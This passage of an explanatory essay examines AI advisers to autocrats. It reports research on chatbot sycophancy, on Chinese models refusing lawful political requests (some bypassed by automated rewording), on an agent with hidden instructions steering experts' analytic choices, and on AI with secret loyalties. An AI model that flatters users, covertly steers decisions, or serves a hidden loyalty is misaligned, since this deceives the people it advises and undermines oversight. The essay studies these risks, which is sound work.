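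Participants also found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests a limit to the demand for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found. Participants in Cheng's experiments received either affirming or disapproving replies, so the experiments did not test whether people want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give.

People may also admire an AI's advice without acting on it. In the experiment described in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advice much more convincing than human advice, but neither kind made them significantly more confident in their decisions or changed what they did when their choices had real consequences for them.

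How much harm a sycophantic adviser does thus seems to depend on how much contrary information it still provides and how much the user has at stake personally. The simulated chatbot passed on one fact at a time, and its sycophantic replies never contained a contrary fact if a supporting one was available. The real chatbot mentioned objections alongside its praise. Most of the 30 decisions were fairly impersonal, while Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own conduct. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* acknowledges that flattery may do more harm where a user's identity or ego is involved.

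### Remedies and current scores

Developers can reduce sycophancy through further training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes early success with artificial examples that taught models not to follow a user's incorrect opinion. The method worked best when the researchers left out examples with claims the model could not judge itself. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. This requires a program that can recognise agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer agrees only through its emphasis. Developers can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering to be reliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

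Users can reduce sycophancy by asking questions instead of stating opinions. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. Turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the researchers tested 440 variations on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rephrasing statements as questions reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%. An official who asks "Will the Ukrainians resist?" should therefore get a more balanced answer than one who writes "I am sure the Ukrainians will not resist."

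Newer models resist some requests for agreement but not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, from naming a cat to taking a job, and required a yes or no answer. Neither answer was wrong, so the test measures how much the wording changes a model's answer rather than how often the model endorses errors.

| Wording | Average share of "yes" answers |
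|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, older models agreed more when the user added "right?" and newer ones agreed less. But when the user plainly stated a preference, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. One recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was 28 percentage points less likely to agree after "right?" and 48 points more likely after "I've settled on it". The figure for "maybe?" is high partly because a model can accept the weaker claim that either name might be better.

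Parikh concludes that the newer models are responding to the form of the request, not to the user's wish for approval. If developers train models against requests of this form, a fixed test will make the problem look solved even though the models still give in to requests worded differently. Scores also depend heavily on the neutral question used for comparison. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, the average share of "yes" answers rose to 71%, and adding "right?" made 81 models significantly less agreeable and none significantly more agreeable.

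*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also sent its opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance neither grew nor shrank significantly across models released since 2024.

### When the user is a ruler

None of these experiments involved a head of state, so any conclusion about rulers is an inference from studies of ordinary people. But the ordinary chatbot devoted 38% of its arguments to the case against the user's leaning. A ruler whose commanders tell him only that all is well, as Saddam Hussein's did in December 2002, could learn something from a commercial model that nobody had altered for him, even if it flattered him as much as it flatters everyone else.

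A ruler would find it harder than an ordinary user to hide his opinions from the model. Asking a question instead of making a statement helps because it reveals less about what the user thinks, but Vladimir Putin published his views on Ukraine in an essay seven months before the invasion. A model that had learned from the essay and could tell that Putin was asking might slant its answer toward his views, even if the question was neutral. His staff could submit the question anonymously, or submit it several times under different identities and compare the answers. Egorov and Sonin propose a similar test, in which researchers vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately to estimate how closely an AI's advice follows the facts. This works even when they cannot change the facts themselves.

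If better-informed users receive less slanted advice, a ruler whose officials hide bad news from him would get worse answers from the same model than a well-briefed one. A ruler would also often ask about his own past decisions, which are closer to the personal conflicts in the *Science* study than to an investment problem. Saddam considered analysing American intentions his speciality and might have welcomed a machine's agreement as proof of his skill. China's army newspaper has warned of a similar danger for commanders.

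The greatest difference is that a ruler's staff can replace a model that displeases him. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of model, which contradict him on 10%, 30% and 50% of important questions, and his staff discard a model the first time it contradicts him. After ten such questions, about 35% of the first kind would remain, 3% of the second and 0.1% of the third. More than 90% of the surviving models would be the most agreeable kind, even if nobody on his staff had asked for flattery.

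Staff could produce the same result faster by retraining a model on the ruler's own ratings. He would then be judging answers to his own questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement rewards agreement most. A commercial model learns from many raters, some of whom will not share a given user's mistakes. If the ruler were the only rater, no one else's ratings would offset his mistakes.

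## Whether models tuned to official ideology can inform the regime's own analysts

A model tuned to please one ruler misleads mainly him, but one tuned to official ideology also affects the analysts and ministry officials whose papers reach him. They need to know things the regime hides from the public, such as how angry people in a province are. Whether a censored model can help them depends partly on whether it lacks the facts or only withholds them.

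### Where ideology enters a model

Whether a model lacks the facts depends on whether ideology entered through its training text, its later training or a filter.

A state shapes the text that models learn from by deleting some material and publishing other material. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), decades of censorship have left little about protests in Chinese online text. A model trained only on such text would lack information about many of them. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of web text that developers use for training. More than 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That was about 41 times the number of documents from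 Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in.

Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles. Afterwards, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-media articles on the same topics had a weaker effect. The experiment did not test whether the model had lost any facts.

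Later training can change a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara's *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a DeepSeek model's written reasoning with its final answers. On sensitive topics, the reasoning contained facts that the answers left out, often replacing them with official rhetoric. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, cites other researchers who found censorship in copies of DeepSeek's R1 running on local computers, so downloading that model does not remove its restrictions.

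Chinese chatbot services also censor with filters that operate outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic between five such services and a web browser while asking 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The services blocked exchanges at the question, web search or answer stage. In some cases the service sent the user's computer a nearly complete answer that the browser never displayed. The system had clearly produced information in those cases, although part of it may have come from the web search.

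An official who controls the system can switch off a filter or retrain a model to stop refusing questions, but if the model lacks facts, they have to come from new text. Outsiders can't always tell which problem a model has. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, its answer described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may never have learned who he was, or its developer may have trained it to avoid him.

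### What China requires of public models

China's government issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in the summer of 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before a company opens a service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must also use lawful training data, screen for illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

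In the approval test CEIAS describes, a company submits 2,000 questions, and its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by answering within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the set. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a model could pass while refusing many legitimate questions that are close to a forbidden subject.

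The regulator also checks models after their release. It ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms improved their blocking of political content.

These rules cover services offered to the public, so they would not prevent a ministry from running a different model for its own staff. But a ministry that buys or downloads a commercial Chinese model gets one whose developer had to pass the test.

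### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, generally in 100 separate conversations with each. Most of the questions were about subjects the government had censored. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were also completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models the researchers checked. An analyst using DeepSeek therefore could not assume that an answer was sound just because the model gave one.

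All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, as expected if censored text were part of the cause. But the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger, and it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that Chinese companies probably restrict their models deliberately to comply with the rules, though their comparison can't prove it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, refused least, but its academic origins may also explain that.

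In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a model refuse a request. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

| English-language requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
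|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only reason for such caution.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests that would help people organise and 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors similarly removed posts that could bring people together but left much criticism online. One explanation is that complaints show leaders which officials and policies are failing. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues argue that a regime with such a filter keeps the restriction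 but loses the information that tolerated criticism used to provide.

The models failed to apply this distinction, but they could recognise it. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the same requests, three of the four Chinese models always complied, and they correctly labelled plain criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. In a separate test, automated rewording often got Chinese models to carry out requests they had first refused. An official who wants to sort petitions by subject may therefore get good work from a model that would refuse to write one. The fourth model, Doubao, refused 62 of 432 classification requests, all of them about organising political action in China, a subject on which a police analyst would probably want help.

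An analyst can at least tell when a model refuses outright to answer. But 23% of the models' political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave little help.

### Effects beyond Chinese politics

In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. The models answered normally on cuisine, geography and most economic subjects. On politically sensitive subjects, Moonshot's Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek did so in about one in four. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The topic triggered these switches regardless of the country's relations with China.

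For a foreign ministry, a model that answers questions about other countries' policies with official Chinese content could be worse than one that refuses to discuss Chinese dissidents. Chinese diplomats already know Beijing's position and need to know Canberra's. When CEIAS asked about each country's policy on Taiwan, official Chinese content displaced much or all of the answer in 42% of cases for Zhipu's GLM and 86% for Alibaba's Qwen. Across the ten worst topics, the average rate rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, the language most Chinese analysts would use. The exact figures are uncertain because CEIAS asked each question once in each language, had another AI model grade the answers, and reached the Chinese models through an intermediary whose suppliers may have added their own instructions.

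Some evidence suggests that political restrictions also affect unrelated work. In a test by the security company CrowdStrike, reported by CEIAS, DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive detail, such as the program's use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50% for the same programming task. This suggests that an engineer or planner could get worse help because of a place name in the request. It does not show that ideological tuning makes models worse at programming in general, and Chinese models do well on technical tests.

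### How a regime's fictions could return to it

Farrell and colleagues argued in 2022 that AI could deepen an autocracy's ignorance even if nobody tuned it to flatter or censor. They were writing about software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions. In their account, democratic leaders learn, if imperfectly, whether a policy has worked from elections, a free press and an opposition. Autocrats suppress these and rely on informers, petitions, secret polls and statistics, which officials manipulate when their careers depend on the numbers.

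China built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but local officials did not use it when Covid appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. They punished doctors who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until an important local political meeting was over. Similarly, when Xi Jinping made ending rural poverty a national goal, some officials improved their figures by forcing villagers into city flats, where they became poor again.

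Software that learns from such records then influences the next set of records. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but the police patrol the first twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will keep sending two-thirds of them to the first district. The arrests will keep appearing to confirm this split, and more arrest data will never show that the districts have equal numbers of dissidents.

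This can happen in a democracy too, but residents can protest and demand a correction. In an autocracy, those who object risk becoming suspects themselves, and officials who share the program's bias have no reason to look for it. Farrell and colleagues see the same danger in software that finds and removes complaints on social media. Deleting the complaints also removes evidence that a policy is failing, so the ruler may mistake silence for support.

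Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called the article's arguments "plausibility claims" and described the political scientist Eddie Yang's test of a similar idea. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. People who have lived with censorship for decades avoid dangerous language in public, so software trained on their posts has few examples of what they might write in a crisis. Giving the software more censored posts hardly improved its accuracy, but giving it posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved it significantly.

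Yang and Margaret Roberts have called this the "authoritarian data problem". Yang tested software that spots dangerous posts, not software that advises leaders, but an AI that had to judge public anger from the same posts would lack the same information. The Twitter result suggests a remedy, since text from abroad filled part of the gap.

### An uncensored model for officials

A state that censors its public models can still give its own officials an uncensored one. China has long done something similar with news. Xinhua, the state news agency, writes restricted bulletins for officials, called *neican* ("internal reference"), with news that the public press leaves out. Farrell points out that autocracies also run opinion polls that only officials may read. Russia's FSB commissioned such polls in Ukraine, and they measured prewar opinion reasonably well.

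Building a less censored model for the regime's own analysts looks feasible. Engineers can leave out the filters, retrain the model to answer sensitive questions and add foreign text to its training data. They can also start from an open foreign model, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama. A government can also let its own offices use foreign services that it blocks for the public, as China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese.

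Foreign models also reflect some of China's official line. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. State media in the training text is a likely cause, although Chinese writing may differ from English in other relevant ways.

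Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the paper's authors, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often. This suggests they have memorised more of the material, but not that their answers are more slanted. An analyst who reads English could avoid part of the slant by asking in English.

Foreign models may also hesitate to criticise autocrats. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, one of them Chinese. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked them in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with strict speech laws, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five freer ones, but the board could not determine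 why.

This matters less to an analyst than to a protester, because refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries when the board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems. Osmonbekov also notes that two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the flyers or poems. A regime willing to use foreign models could therefore avoid most of its own censorship on subjects that people abroad write about freely.

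### False documents and frightened users

An uncensored model would still depend on the regime's own documents for facts that outsiders cannot see. Suppose that 60% of an army's units are ready to fight and that all of these report it. Let *f* be the share of unready units that also report being ready. The chance that a unit which reports being ready really is ready is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*f*)

If no unready unit lies (*f* = 0), a unit that reports it is ready is certain to be ready. If half of the unready units lie, the chance is 75%. If they all lie, it is 60%, the same as the overall share of units that are ready, so an analyst who knew that share would learn nothing from the reports. To discount the reports, a model would need to know *f*, which it would struggle to learn from the archives if earlier reports were false too.

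The model would do better with evidence that the units did not write, such as satellite estimates of a harvest. In Wuhan, a model that read only the city's official reports would have found no new cases, even if it were free of ideology. A model with access to the doctors' own messages might have found the outbreak.

China's internal bulletins have the same weakness. Only officials can read them, but that does not protect their authors from superiors who dislike the contents. Xinhua was already producing such bulletins during the Great Leap Forward, yet the government still exported record amounts of grain in 1959.

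Analysts may also be afraid to ask the model the right questions. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number, and that mainland numbers are tied to identity cards. A secure government system would probably also record its users' questions, if only to catch spies. An analyst who asked whether an invasion would fail, or what would happen if the leader died, would leave evidence of having considered it. How much this would deter officials is unknown, but the Republican Guard commanders who hid their doubts from Saddam Hussein in 2002 would have had little reason to type them into such a system.

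Analysts who did ask would then have to report the answer. In 1995, Saddam's officers used figures from an American report on the air war in a study, and he ordered them to correct the study.

A ministry could make it safer to ask awkward questions by having the model answer a fixed list every week that includes the most awkward ones, so that no analyst had to choose to raise them. This would help most with foreign affairs, because many of the sources would be people who do not fear the ruler.

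## Who controls what an AI adviser tells the ruler

Whoever wrote that weekly list of questions, chose the model's sources or passed on its answers would have some power over what the ruler learned. The people who build, instruct and supply an AI adviser may have careers to advance and rivals to support, even if the adviser itself has neither.

### Dependence on a few engineers

Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that autocrats can use AI to get around the loyalty-competence trade-off, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them. Either way, autocrats need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain the systems. These people are few and hard to replace, and rulers cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and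 later auctioned off the throne.

When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might depend on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds. Engineers who had made a deal with a rebel could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. They would not have to invent false reports, and the ruler might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault.

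Gunitsky's examples are better evidence that rulers depend on engineers than that engineers betray them. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. That suggests it thought them hard to replace, though Russia's banks and telephone networks need programmers too. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 because of resistance from the officials it monitored, not from engineers.

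The argument nevertheless identifies a gap in the idea that an AI adviser cannot be bribed, because plotters can bribe an engineer instead. In Egorov and Sonin's model of human advisers, a ruler who survives always discovers whether her adviser hid a danger. Suppose she discovers an engineer's concealment only with probability *d*, and otherwise keeps paying him. The smallest reward that would tempt him then falls to

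*R*∗ = *w* + *d* ((1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ)) (*w* + π)

In the earlier example with θ = 0.9, an adviser who sees danger hides it 46.8% of the time. With *d* = ¼, that rises to 56.8%.

### Sources, instructions, alerts and summaries

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Xuechen Niu compares AI systems in government with the officials who managed paperwork for China's emperors. The emperors kept the right to decide but often could not check the information behind their decisions. In Niu's account, whoever controls the paperwork can govern without overthrowing anyone.

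An AI that answers questions from a large archive usually starts with a search that scores each document by how closely it matches the question and passes only the best matches to the language model. Whoever sets up the archive and the scoring can therefore keep a report out of the answer without deleting it. Niu sees a precedent in the later Tang dynasty, when emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others. If a report of famine reached the emperor only after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision.

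An operator can also give the model standing instructions, which are included in every conversation but which the user normally does not see. These might be to keep answers short, to prefer one ministry's figures to another's, or to favour a particular option.

A system that warns of threats also needs a threshold for raising an alert. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that a low threshold produces false alarms, while a high one misses real threats. For example, software might score 10,000 officials, ten of whom are plotting against the ruler. At a low threshold, it might flag nine plotters and about 500 innocent officials. At a higher one, it might flag four plotters and about 50 innocent officials. An engineer who wanted to protect a plotter could raise the threshold and truthfully report that false alarms had fallen by 90%.

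Alerts can also determine the outcome of cases that a person is supposed to decide. The Dutch tax authority used software to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and the software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officers could in theory review each file, but according to Niu, the flag in practice created a presumption of guilt that they could not overcome.

Finally, whoever or whatever writes the summary has some control over what the ruler learns. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself, which left emperors with more documents than one man could handle. Secretaries came to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer, and an official history records that he approved whatever they proposed. Approving was quicker, because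 disagreeing meant going back to the documents. A ruler who receives an AI's fluent summary of a hundred reports faces much the same choice between accepting the summary and going back to the reports.

An emperor could ask other people, but they might fear the intermediary more than him. Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty's second emperor, once presented a deer at court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked those around him what it was. Some kept silent, some agreed with Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. An official who doubted an AI adviser might be just as careful about saying so if a powerful minister had sponsored it.

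These stories show how control of paperwork can work, but not how often AI will produce the same result. Niu's statistical test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and no autocracies. In these countries, governments with more services online were less likely to have an AI failure recorded in a public database the following year. The clearest estimate is based on only six countries, and Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish governments that had fewer failures from those whose failures did not become public.

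### A hidden lean in expert work

A randomised trial published by the AI company Anthropic on 27 October 2026 provides better evidence about standing instructions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports it in full. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They estimated how much an advice programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative and recommended whether to extend or end it.

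Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced. Both options were defensible each time.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels of output, or changes in output over time |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme |
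| Weighting | Each farm equally, or by production |
| Recommendation | Extend the programme, or end it |

A coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

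On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of these decisions, so participants often had not yet formed a view. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

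The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned leans on the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who wants a particular conclusion may therefore be able to get it by influencing only how analysts measure the problem.

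Banning such agents would have a drawback. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median analysis took 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it.

### From analysts to a head of state

A ruler seldom chooses a statistical method, so the trial's results apply more to his analysts than to him. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian analysts could have based a forecast of Ukrainian resistance on the FSB's finding that few Ukrainians trusted the presidency, or on its finding that most trusted the army. An AI assistant with a hidden bias could have steered them toward either finding without inventing anything. They might then have defended the choice to their superiors as their own.

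The participants had experience with the method but not with farming, and nothing in their own lives depended on the answer. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was low-stakes and fairly neutral in values. She suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the AI's bias is closer to their own. Rulers often hold strong views about the wars they are considering. If she is right, a hidden bias in an AI adviser would have had little chance of persuading Saddam Hussein that the United States would fight. It could more easily have strengthened his belief that the United States would not, or settled a technical point on which he had no opinion.

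The trial also did not test whether experts would accept a bad option, since both options were reasonable. Another experiment, published in PNAS in September 2026, tested this with members of the public. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated their options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Those AIs raised the odds that a person would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

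Expertise may protect people from an AI's plain errors better than from its bias toward one of two sound methods. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals doing a data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output. In Anthropic's trial, checking for mistakes would not have helped because the agent's options were not mistakes. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in that trial, according to IT之家.

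### Hidden loyalties

An inspector with access to the system can read its standing instructions, but a preference that developers have trained into the model is much harder to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of AI with "secret loyalties" in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Such a system would appear to serve its users or the law while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group.

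A model with a secret loyalty could run in every ministry at once, unlike a human spy in a single post, because a government may derive all its AI systems from a few original models. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI projects are the most likely to build in such a loyalty, though officials or foreign adversaries could also do it. If AI systems did most of the development work, a company's chief executive could have them build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any employee knowing.

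Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on coups, and on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack. An AI adviser could do damage with far less ability. It could answer honestly for years and mislead the ruler only about one general or one border. But their report describes a possible danger rather than a known case, and a model that has to detect when to deceive could also pick the wrong moment and be discovered.

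### Foreign suppliers

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced models and will have to rent them from abroad. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has announced some of the most ambitious plans for automated government, but according to Gunitsky, OpenAI and Oracle will operate its giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. This puts American companies, which are subject to American law, in charge of the computers.

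The US government has reportedly cut off access to AI models once already. Gunitsky writes that a Commerce Department export order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who relied on those models would have lost them without doing anything to provoke it.

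A ruler notices when an adviser stops answering, but he might not notice if a supplier changed the model's instructions or a foreign government learned his plans from his questions. Gunitsky's account contains no evidence that either has happened. Still, a ruler who feared either might avoid asking about the decisions on which he most needed advice.

Foreigners also make safer guards because they usually lack the local following needed to seize power. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard for this reason, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion against internal revolts. A foreign AI company is similarly unlikely to join a palace plot. Using one reduces the danger from the ruler's own elite but makes him dependent on another state. This arrangement suits a US ally better than a country the United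 States may sanction.

### Rival systems, audits and local models

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If two engineering teams would each independently hide a given danger half the time, both would hide it only a quarter of the time. The benefit disappears if one office selects the documents for both systems. Even an honest system has tendencies, which a rival company's model may share. In a check reported by KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

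Outside auditors could examine a model for hidden loyalties, but only if its owner lets them. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it relied solely on the company's document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they expect different terms in future. An autocrat could force a domestic developer to give auditors full access, but would have less leverage over a foreign one. He would also need auditors who understood the system, and would have to trust them instead of the engineers.

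Some checks require less expertise. Niu proposes that a system keep a record of the documents it found but left out, with the reason for each omission. A reviewer could then notice that reports from one province never reached the summary. Niu also suggests requiring officials to inspect the evidence before they approve an important draft, and keeping the people who tune a system separate from those who decide whether it is safe to use. The record of omissions would not reveal a report that someone had kept out of the archive, so the ruler would still need another source, such as an occasional visit to the province.

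Running a model on the government's own computers would protect a ruler from suddenly losing access and keep his questions from the supplier. It would not remove any loyalty or official line that training had put into the model. It would also give more power to the domestic engineers who maintain the model, whom Gunitsky and Schneier warn about. A ruler could use a local model for questions about his own plans and compare its answers with a foreign model's on less sensitive subjects, provided that different people ran the two.

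## Whether leaders accept unwelcome advice from people or machines

Even if nobody tampers with an AI adviser, a ruler may reject its accurate warnings. Joseph Stalin rejected dozens of warnings from human sources before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941.

### What Stalin heard in 1941

Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 but spent the year before invading it building up its army in eastern Europe. Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings of the invasion. Greenspan reports on History.com that Soviet intelligence is said to have named the date exactly or almost exactly 47 times in the ten days before the attack.

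Soviet officers in Prague reported German troops and equipment moving towards the border. The spy Richard Sorge reported from Tokyo that the German ambassador there thought war was inevitable, but gave no date. A telegram of 20 June from Sofia, listed in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, raised the possibility of a military confrontation on 21 or 22 June.

Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, took one such warning to Stalin in person. Fitin (2015) recalls in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* that a message from Berlin on 16 June said Hitler had decided to attack on the 22nd. Stalin summoned him the next day and asked who the source was. Fitin described a well-informed German in the Air Ministry who opposed the Nazis. Stalin answered, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

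Fitin wrote this in 1970 for an anniversary of Soviet foreign intelligence, so he had reason to flatter his service. But he admits that he left the meeting wondering whether his agent was wrong and cabled Berlin to check, though Germany invaded before he got an answer.

Stalin did take some precautions. He had moved troops west, and on the afternoon of 21 June he ordered Moscow's air defences to 75% readiness. But he would not let the army on the border take up combat positions, and he let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory. That evening, when a German deserter warned of an attack within hours, Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict. According to Fitin, Stalin ordered border units to prepare for combat that day, but it was too late.

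### Why he could explain the warnings away

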